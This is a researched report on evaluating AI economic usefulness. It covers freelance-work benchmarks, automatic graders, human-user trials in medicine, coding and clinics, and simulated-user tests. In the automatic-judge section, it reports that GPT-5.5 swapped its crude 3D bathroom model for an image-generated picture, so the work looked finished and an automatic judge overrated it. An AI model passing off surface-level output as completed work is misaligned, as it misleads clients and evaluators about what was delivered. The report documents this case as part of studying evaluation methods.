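Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought work that freelancers had already finished. They recruited 358 people through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and paid an average of $41 for each project's brief, input files and final product. The team collected 550 projects this way, found others elsewhere, and kept 240 after checking and cleaning. The 240 projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, jewellery designs and web games. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few much larger projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

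Evaluators study the brief and both products, then decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three people judge each project, and the majority decides. The team had tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every requirement and still look unprofessional. The evaluators are trained workers and subject experts who put themselves in the client's place, so their verdict is a proxy for the actual client's opinion.

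At launch the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%), one more than either Grok 4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many failures were obvious. About 36% of the agents' products were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Another kind of failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

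The agents' setup also improved. At launch, an agent's attempt at a project cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. Agents got a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The better setup probably explains some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, but nobody has measured how much.

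### Why the scores differ

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220 published and graded | 240 |
| Origin | Experts wrote tasks based on their work | Mostly finished freelance projects |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Median value | $175 | $200 |
| Success | At least as good as the professional's product | At least as good, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
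| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5's score | 39.0% | 1.7% |

The written standards are too similar to explain much of the gap. Both count a usable but clearly weaker product as a failure.

The teams applied those standards differently, which explains a little more. Two GDPval experts who graded the same product agreed only 71% of the time. Random grading would give every model a score of about 50%, so disagreement pulls low scores up towards that figure. Mazeika and colleagues used majority votes and rechecked every success, which removes passes given by mistake. They rechecked only 50 failures and found no mistakes, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best score at launch. Even an error rate that high would leave GPT-5 below 8%.

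Their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is expected when nearly every product fails. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the products would agree about 95% of the time.

Shorter projects alone would probably not have raised scores on the Remote Labor Index much, although its median freelance project takes more than twice as long as the median GDPval task. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as the professional's hours rose. Agents still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

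Differences in the kind of work probably explain most of the gap. GDPval includes some video and design files, but Mazeika and colleagues associate it mainly with writing, web research and administration. Their own benchmark is full of 3D models, animation, audio and architectural drawings, and covers 72 file types, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). An agent that makes a video has to watch it to notice that the voice and pictures don't match. Many agents failed because they couldn't check their work this way. The few successes when the benchmark launched included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

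The selection of projects made this difference larger. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. They also left out work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or waiting to see results, such as improving a website's position in search engines. That left projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Adding the writing projects would probably raise Claude Fable 5.2's figure of 41.3%, and adding the tutoring might lower it, so the figure does not measure the share of all freelance work that the model can do.

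An agent's score can depend heavily on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of documents and 5% of animations. It scores 49% if the test is 80% documents and 20% animations, and 10.5% if the test is 10% documents and 90% animations.

Researchers disagree about which mix of occupations is right. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that choosing occupations by their share of the economy is a mistake, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from the few fields where the best models are worth their price. Their benchmark covers eleven such fields, including chip design and quantitative trading. When they released it in November 2026, the best model scored 12%. GDPval's choice of occupations makes more sense for studying office work in general, while the GDPx selection is better suited to following the strongest models.

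Tests of work can also rank the same models differently, even though Zhu found that scores on economic and academic benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. In Anthropic's table, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeds on almost twice as many Remote Labor Index projects as Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher rating (1,800 to 1,785) on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work.

### Can software judge the work?

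The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and compared it with the human evaluators. The judge was an agent that opened both products in the appropriate programs, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team set the judge's pass mark so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as people had. Then they gave it the work of two newer models.

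| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost as people did (a correlation of 0.90), but it made the two new ones look two to three times as successful as they were. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, and agents are still bad at operating the software this requires. A pass mark that works for earlier models can become unreliable once newer ones produce work that looks right at first glance.

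GDPval's automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. A coin toss would get 50% on this measure. The grader is based on GPT-5, and it matched the experts less well on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. They still recommend grading by human experts, and they exclude 12 of the 220 tasks from automatic grading, some because the grader has no internet access or can run only Python.

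Both checks suggest that software grading is useful for following progress between human evaluations, but not for deciding whether a model is good enough for a client. Readers of a new score on either benchmark therefore need to know who or what graded it.

### What the realism costs

Expert grading is the largest recurring cost for GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At a little over an hour each, these would take one person about a year of full-time work. An automatic grader that took a few minutes per comparison would save most of this time, so developers are tempted to use one.

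Grading the Remote Labor Index takes much less time so far. An evaluator needs 11.4 minutes per project on average, so three evaluators can judge all 240 projects in under 140 hours of combined work. They are fast partly because they can stop as soon as they find a fatal flaw. As agents improve, evaluators will have to inspect more of each product, and Mazeika and colleagues expect both grading time and disagreements to increase. The cost of running the agents has also risen. With a limit of $150 per project, one attempt at every project could cost up to $36,000.

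Good tasks are also hard to obtain. Buying finished projects for $41 is cheaper than paying for new ones, but the team then had to remove clients' names, replace logos and check that each brief contained everything a stranger would need. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report working with 14 specialised suppliers to make 206 tasks.

These costs keep the tests small. Five graded tasks per occupation are far too few for a law firm to judge how well a model does legal work. If each task were graded pass or fail, the margin of error for one occupation could reach 44 percentage points. The overall scores are more precise. With 240 projects, the margin on Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% is about 6 points, so its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is not due to chance. The published GDPval tasks cover 14% (208 of 1,470) of the tasks that the US Department of Labor's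 database lists for these occupations.

Anyone can inspect GDPval's 220 public requests, but developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident. Mazeika and colleagues published only ten projects and kept 230 private. This protects the score from such training, but outsiders can't repeat the test or check the private projects for faults.

### Finished products and jobs

Even with these limits, there is a good case that such tests are the best guide to a model's economic usefulness before people adopt it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that statistics on adoption and productivity arrive late because companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology. A work test can give evidence within weeks of a model's release. Each task also has a price, and the test compares the model with a professional rather than only with other models, which helps show whether the model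 is good enough.

The argument against these tests is that people are paid for more than finished products. They find out what the client needs, decide what to do next, notice when a request makes no sense and answer for the result. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could succeed on all their projects and still do worse than people at work the projects don't include. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gives a recent example from the research group Epoch AI, which tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them lead its general index of AI capabilities.

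Somebody also has to check the product. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the work alone if it isn't good enough:

*expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − success rate) × expert's time*

An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's attempt. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and succeeds 39% of the time. If the expert does the task whenever the model fails, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it shortens the work by only 11%. A model that succeeds less than about 28% of the time makes the work slower, as GPT-4o did with a success rate of 12.5%. Even a model that always succeeded would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing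 each attempt.

Real savings could be larger than the formula estimates, because experts get faster at reviewing and can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. Savings could also be smaller, because the formula assumes that experts notice every bad product and leaves out the harm from a catastrophic one that gets through. Only trials with people at work can show how often experts miss bad products.

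## What happens when people use the model?

A benchmark gives the model a complete question and scores the answer. A person who uses the model has to describe the problem first, and may leave out a detail that matters. The model replies to that description, and the person then decides which parts of the reply to trust. If the description, the reply and the decision were each right 80% of the time, independently, the whole exchange would succeed 51% of the time. People can also improve on the model by noticing a mistake or asking again, so a person with a model may score lower or higher than the model alone.

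In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues proposed HALIE, an early framework for measuring this. They pointed out that evaluators usually judge only the quality of the finished output, from an outsider's point of view. HALIE adds the process of using the model, the user's point of view, and preferences such as enjoyment. Combining the two options on each of these three dimensions gives eight kinds of measure, of which standard benchmarks use one. For a message summary, the other kinds would include how often the reader went back to the original messages and whether she found the summary helpful.

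Lee and colleagues had people use four models of the GPT-3 generation for five tasks, including crosswords and summarising, and recorded 1,015 sessions. The model that did worst on its own sometimes did as well as the others, or better, when people used it.

### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each read a description of a patient and imagined being that person. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema.

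Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and list the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each one. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that would fit each scenario.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each chatted with a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

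When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high as theirs, which works out to a little under half of cases.

The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People did so about 43% of the time, and having a chatbot made no significant difference compared with a web search. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The level of care is probably a more important measure than the diagnosis, because a patient who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know what was wrong.

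People didn't notice this. Those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions.

### Where the advice was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see roughly where the correct information disappeared.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
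|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop, about 26 percentage points on average, happened during the conversation. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario, for example, didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

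The models were partly at fault. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got the advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, but a doctor would have asked the other person about this.

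The second drop, of at least 34 points, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. People listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

The size of the total gap depends partly on the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that names five conditions has more chances of a match than a person who names one. But this can't explain why people who used a model were less successful than the control group, who were scored the same way.

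### Would a cheaper test have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper tests. The first used 236 medical exam questions from the MedQA benchmark that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario. Some of this mismatch may be noise, since there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on brain haemorrhage.

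The researchers then replaced the people with simulated patients. GPT-4o read each scenario, played the patient and asked one of the three models for help. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Real people using the models had named relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and the simulation reproduced a little over half of that drop.

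Simulating patients was much less useful for finding out which scenarios people would struggle with. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right care either every time or never, while real people varied. When simulated GPT-4o users did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real users did only about 3 points better. There was no relationship between how well simulated and real users named conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios, but they give evaluators little reason to replace real participants with simulated ones.

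### How far the medical result applies

The participants weren't ill. They worked from a written description, earned £2.25 and had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. It isn't obvious which way this distorts the result. A person in real pain knows where it hurts without looking it up, and has a strong reason to keep asking. But fear may make it harder to describe symptoms clearly, and real patients don't have the relevant details written down for them. The scenarios also covered mostly common conditions, which people may recognise without help.

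The bigger limitation is the age of the models, since the data come from August to October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users would benefit or whether the gap would grow. Better medical knowledge alone can't narrow the gap much, because the models could already produce the right answer in most cases. A model that asks for missing symptoms and ends with one clear recommendation might reduce both drops. Some newer models may do this, but finding out whether it helps would require repeating the experiment.

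### Benchmark questions as conversations

The exam questions in the Oxford study differed from the scenarios people saw, so the comparison changed the questions as well as adding a human user. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) used the same 396 multiple-choice questions throughout, taken from MMLU and covering mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They recruited 650 online workers for the main experiment. Each worker answered some questions alone and others after chatting with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The workers received $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers collected 7,336 conversations, including those from two pilot studies.

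Benchmarks often allow the model to reply only with a letter from A to D. Chang and colleagues found that scores from this format differed from users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When they let the model answer in its own words and had another model extract the choice, the difference fell to 10 points. This change makes the test noticeably more realistic at almost no cost.

Even then, the scores greatly exaggerated the difference between the two models. GPT-4o led by 25 points when the models answered alone, but by only 9 when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they had first tried the question themselves. A company choosing between an expensive model and one that runs on a phone might well decide differently after seeing the smaller figures.

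Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user entering the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. For example, one question required users to pick which of four numbers does not give 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. Someone who types only "what rounds to 500?" may get a correct explanation and still not know which option to choose.

Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of them, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. Most of the errors therefore arose before the user had to decide, whereas in the Oxford study the larger drop came at the decision. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A mathematics question has one answer, which the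 user can copy, but the Oxford study's medical conversations often ended with several suggestions, most of them wrong.

Users also corrected some of the models' mistakes. People using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. People using GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes for them to catch, did better than the model alone on 15% and worse on 57%.

Among people who tried a question first, the chatbot led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Someone who could answer 50 of 100 questions correctly alone would gain 27 correct answers and lose 5. If the same rates applied to everyone, the benefit would disappear for someone already right 84% of the time. The rates surely differ between people, but the calculation suggests why experts may gain less than beginners.

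The chatbots clearly helped in this experiment but not in the Oxford one, partly because the comparison was different. Chang and colleagues compared chatbot users with people who were supposed to work without help, while the Oxford team compared them with people who could search the web. The Oxford comparison is usually more relevant to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot. Like the Oxford participants, Chang's workers had to ask about a problem somebody else had chosen, which may have made them less careful about explaining it.

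### Developers in their own projects

In a field study, participants work on their own problems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR with 16 software developers. The developers had an average of five years' experience on the public projects they worked on, which averaged more than a million lines of code.

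The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. Listing the tasks first matters because a developer with AI might otherwise choose different tasks or split one task into several. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

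Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed they had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

The interval almost reaches zero, so the slowdown could be very small, but a saving as large as the one developers reported is hard to reconcile with the data. The estimate also depends on an adjustment for task difficulty. Tasks took 34% longer on average with AI, but judging by the developers' forecasts, those tasks happened to be slightly harder, and correcting for this reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%.

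Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Developers expected too much of the AI, they already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. Developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The trial was too small to measure how much each cause contributed, but the first two fit the ChatBench calculation, in which people who already do well have less to gain and more to lose.

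Earlier studies had mostly found that AI made developers faster. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, developers finished 56% faster with AI, but their task was to build a very basic web server that only had to pass automatic tests. The projects in METR's trial also require documentation, tests and a consistent style, and another developer usually reviews the code. The researchers had early evidence that an AI agent could often write the core of a solution for these projects but failed to meet all the other requirements.

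Measuring output in lines of code would have shown a large gain from the same work, because developers also wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed.

### People who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the trial's results.

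| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates are compatible with no effect, but the main problem is that the trial left out some developers and tasks. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to refuse.

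Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Holding back these tasks can make the trial understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If the developer holds back two of the four, the trial measures a saving of 2 hours out of 16, or 12.5%.

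This had already happened to some extent in the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the tasks kept out of the study were the ones that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

Some developers in the second trial were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the original task had taken. METR (2026) concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, and that the raw figures are likely to understate the gain. But the data are only very weak evidence of how much the speedup has changed.

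Every alternative has a weakness. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to join. Surveys avoid the problem. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, as distinct from its speed. If a researcher uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but the chart was hardly worth building, AI has sped up the work without adding much value. The distinction is useful, but the answers are self-reports, and the developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

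METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that let every participant use AI, which removes one reason to refuse to take part. The researchers gave everyone the same task, speeding up a program that trains a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot measures only the difference between two models, on one task that the researchers chose.

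### Clinicians in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured patient outcomes at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Kenya. The trial included 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly gave 52 of them an assistant based on GPT-4o, which read the notes they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician can't easily forget advice about one patient when treating the next.

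The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, for example when a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had received an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients to check for treatment failure, and doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in made the final decision about whether treatment had failed.

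Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. A plausible explanation for the reversal is that the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. Clinicians with the AI saw 329 of the 353 patients at one clinic and 90 of the 675 at another, so differences between clinics could easily affect the unadjusted percentages. Any estimate of the effect would be imprecise because there were only 196 failures in total.

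Agweyu and colleagues put the result at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take more than four times as many patients, and they report a calculation that detecting modest changes in rare outcomes, such as death or hospital admission, would take more than 100,000.

Doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits did rate the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians with the AI more highly. In an earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network, a nearly identical tool had improved the notes and reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. Agweyu and colleagues see the better notes as evidence of better care. They may be partly right, but clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the notes, which could improve the notes without changing the care. Even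 if care improved, it had little room to reduce failures, because most patients recover without perfect treatment.

As in the Oxford study, good advice often had less effect than it could have. Doctors reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had shown a red signal, and considered its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of the cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified. Even trained clinicians evidently have difficulty deciding what to do with a model's advice.

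### What human studies cost

Paying participants can be cheap. The Oxford team paid 1,298 people about £2,900, and the base pay for Chang and colleagues' main experiment was about $3,250. Experts cost far more. METR's first trial involved roughly 490 hours of work, or about $74,000 at $150 an hour. In Kenya, the model cost four cents per patient, or less than $200 for everyone treated with it, but the telephone calls and expert reviews must have cost many times as much.

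Each of these studies also covers only one use. Judging by the record that Miller and Tang used, a hundred well-chosen tests might represent about half of what people do with a model like Claude. Running that many trials like METR's would cost over $7 million in developers' pay alone, and the results might still be too imprecise to tell two good models apart.

Researchers also give up some control, as McGrath's account of field studies would predict. Developers in METR's study sometimes didn't use the AI available to them, and a software error in Kenya briefly gave the assistant to clinicians who weren't supposed to have it. Even in an online experiment, the Oxford team had to replace 98 participants because the models failed to respond.

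The cost that critics mention most is delay.

| Study | Data collected | Published | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | August to October 2024 | 2026 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |
| METR's first trial | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| Agweyu and colleagues | April to July 2025 | June 2026 | GPT-4o |

Data collection took no more than five months in any of these studies. In the two medical studies, most of the delay came from analysis and publication, while METR published within weeks. A team that wants its results to be current can therefore save more time by releasing them early than by shortening the trial. But some delay is unavoidable, and Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their result a "temporal benchmark", a measurement of one model at one time.

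Adam Mahdi, who co-led the Oxford study, argues in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that medical chatbots need rigorous testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. The comparison is persuasive about the risk to patients, but a chatbot may be running on a different model before the results appear, whereas a medicine stays the same for decades after its trial.

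### What lasts when the model is replaced

A slow study can still be useful after a newer model comes out, because it can show how people use models, and their behavior may change much less than the models do. People leave out details because they don't know which ones matter, and a new release doesn't change that. They may also keep misjudging how much time a tool saves them.

There is some evidence for such lasting patterns. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between university students and AI tools. Some of the tools were meant to teach through questions and hints, but students mostly tried to get answers. When a tool was optional, 59% of the semester's interactions took place in a single exam week. When a course encouraged students to use AI throughout, they often pasted in the assignment questions.

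How a course used the tool predicted students' behaviour better than the tool's design did. The data come from only a few courses in different subjects, so other differences between the courses may explain part of this. But Kobler and colleagues cite a study from 2004, long before language models, in which 72% of students' requests for help from tutoring software were unproductive attempts to get around the teaching. If this pattern has persisted despite the change in technology, it will probably continue with the next model.

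The evidence is weaker for the other patterns. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that a model's score alone could be a poor guide to results with people, and this was still true two years later with much better models. But the Oxford study, ChatBench and the Kenyan trial all used GPT-4o, so they can't show whether people will have as much trouble with its successors. The size of an effect is likely to become outdated first. METR's ten returning developers went from probably slower to probably faster within about a year, though selection makes the exact change uncertain.

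An old study can still help an evaluator design a cheap new test. For example, the evaluator could write a message about a terrible headache and a stiff neck, leave out that the headache started suddenly, and check whether a new model's reply includes a question about how it started. Running this test on every release would cost a few cents. It wouldn't show whether people go to hospital, which would take another study with participants.

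## Can simulated users replace people?

Studies with people are slow and each covers only one use, so many evaluators have a language model play the person instead. This *simulated user* receives a goal, the facts a person would know and often a persona, such as an impatient customer. It writes the person's side of a conversation with the system under test. A simulated user can answer the system's questions or object to its mistakes because it writes new messages, unlike OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays messages that real users have already sent.

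### A simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one shop task, the simulated user is told to play Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and very brief. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchanges, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

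The agent can't see these instructions, so it has to find out what she wants by talking to her. It has tools for looking up and changing orders, and a rulebook. The rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent can't do both. The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool use, and ends the conversation by writing a special marker.

Software then compares the shop's database with the one correct final state. The agent passes if it has returned the bottle, changed nothing else and told the customer both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. This check is fast and needs no judge, but it works only if each task has exactly one right outcome. It also misses some faults, such as an agent breaking the shop's rules by returning the bottle without asking for confirmation.

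### Why evaluators simulate users

The simulated customer cost 23 cents per task in 2024. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared real and simulated users in maths tutoring and document writing. A conversation cost $5.33 to $6.50 with a person and at most 17 cents with a simulator.

Simulated users are easier to reuse than people. A simulated user such as Mei Davis can bring the same request to every new version of an agent, or to one version eight times to test its reliability, whereas a person would remember the earlier attempts. Simulation also allows tests that would be unsafe with people, such as checking how an unfinished model replies to someone who describes an overdose.

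Newer tests continue to use the method. *T1-Bench* (2026), for example, tests searches, bookings and cancellations in several service industries without any human participants.

### People in the simulator's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three people did each task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had 31 models play the same customers with the same agent. The people and models also rated the agent, for example on how efficient and human-like it was.

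To compare the models with the people, Zhou and colleagues calculated an index that averages six scores out of 100. Four of the scores measure behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how the customer handles uncertainty and questions, and how the customer reacts to errors. Each combines several simple counts. If a behaviour occurs at rate *M* with the model and *H* with people, the score for that count is

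100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives GPT-4o a score of about 7 for short messages.

Another score measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's. The last measures outcomes, using the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculate

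ECE = sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group × |success rate with the simulator − success rate with people|)

The outcome score is 100 × (1 − ECE). Suppose a test has 100 tasks in three groups:

| | 20 hard tasks | 50 medium tasks | 30 easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's success with the simulator | 30% | 70% | 95% |
| Agent's success with people | 40% | 60% | 90% |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.085, so the outcome score is 91.5. The overall success rates, 69.5% and 65%, differ by only 4.5 points because the simulator makes the hard tasks look harder and the others easier. Measuring the groups separately prevents such errors from cancelling out.

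The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0 on the index. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with each other.

| Score out of 100 | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 26.4 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| Uncertainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 50.8 |
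| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 48.9 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's outcomes as well as people matched each other's, but its index, which is an average, is low because it behaved so differently from them. An evaluator who only needs a success rate may not care about some of these differences, such as whether simulated customers use too many dashes, which is one measure of communication style.

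The 97.4 for people's ratings also looks too high, since it would mean that people who had separate conversations gave almost identical ratings. Even without the ratings, people would still lead DeepSeek-V3.1 by about 15 points.

### Easier customers

In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o's reply was in full sentences and included that it didn't remember the order number. The person took eight messages to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o. Across all the tasks, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

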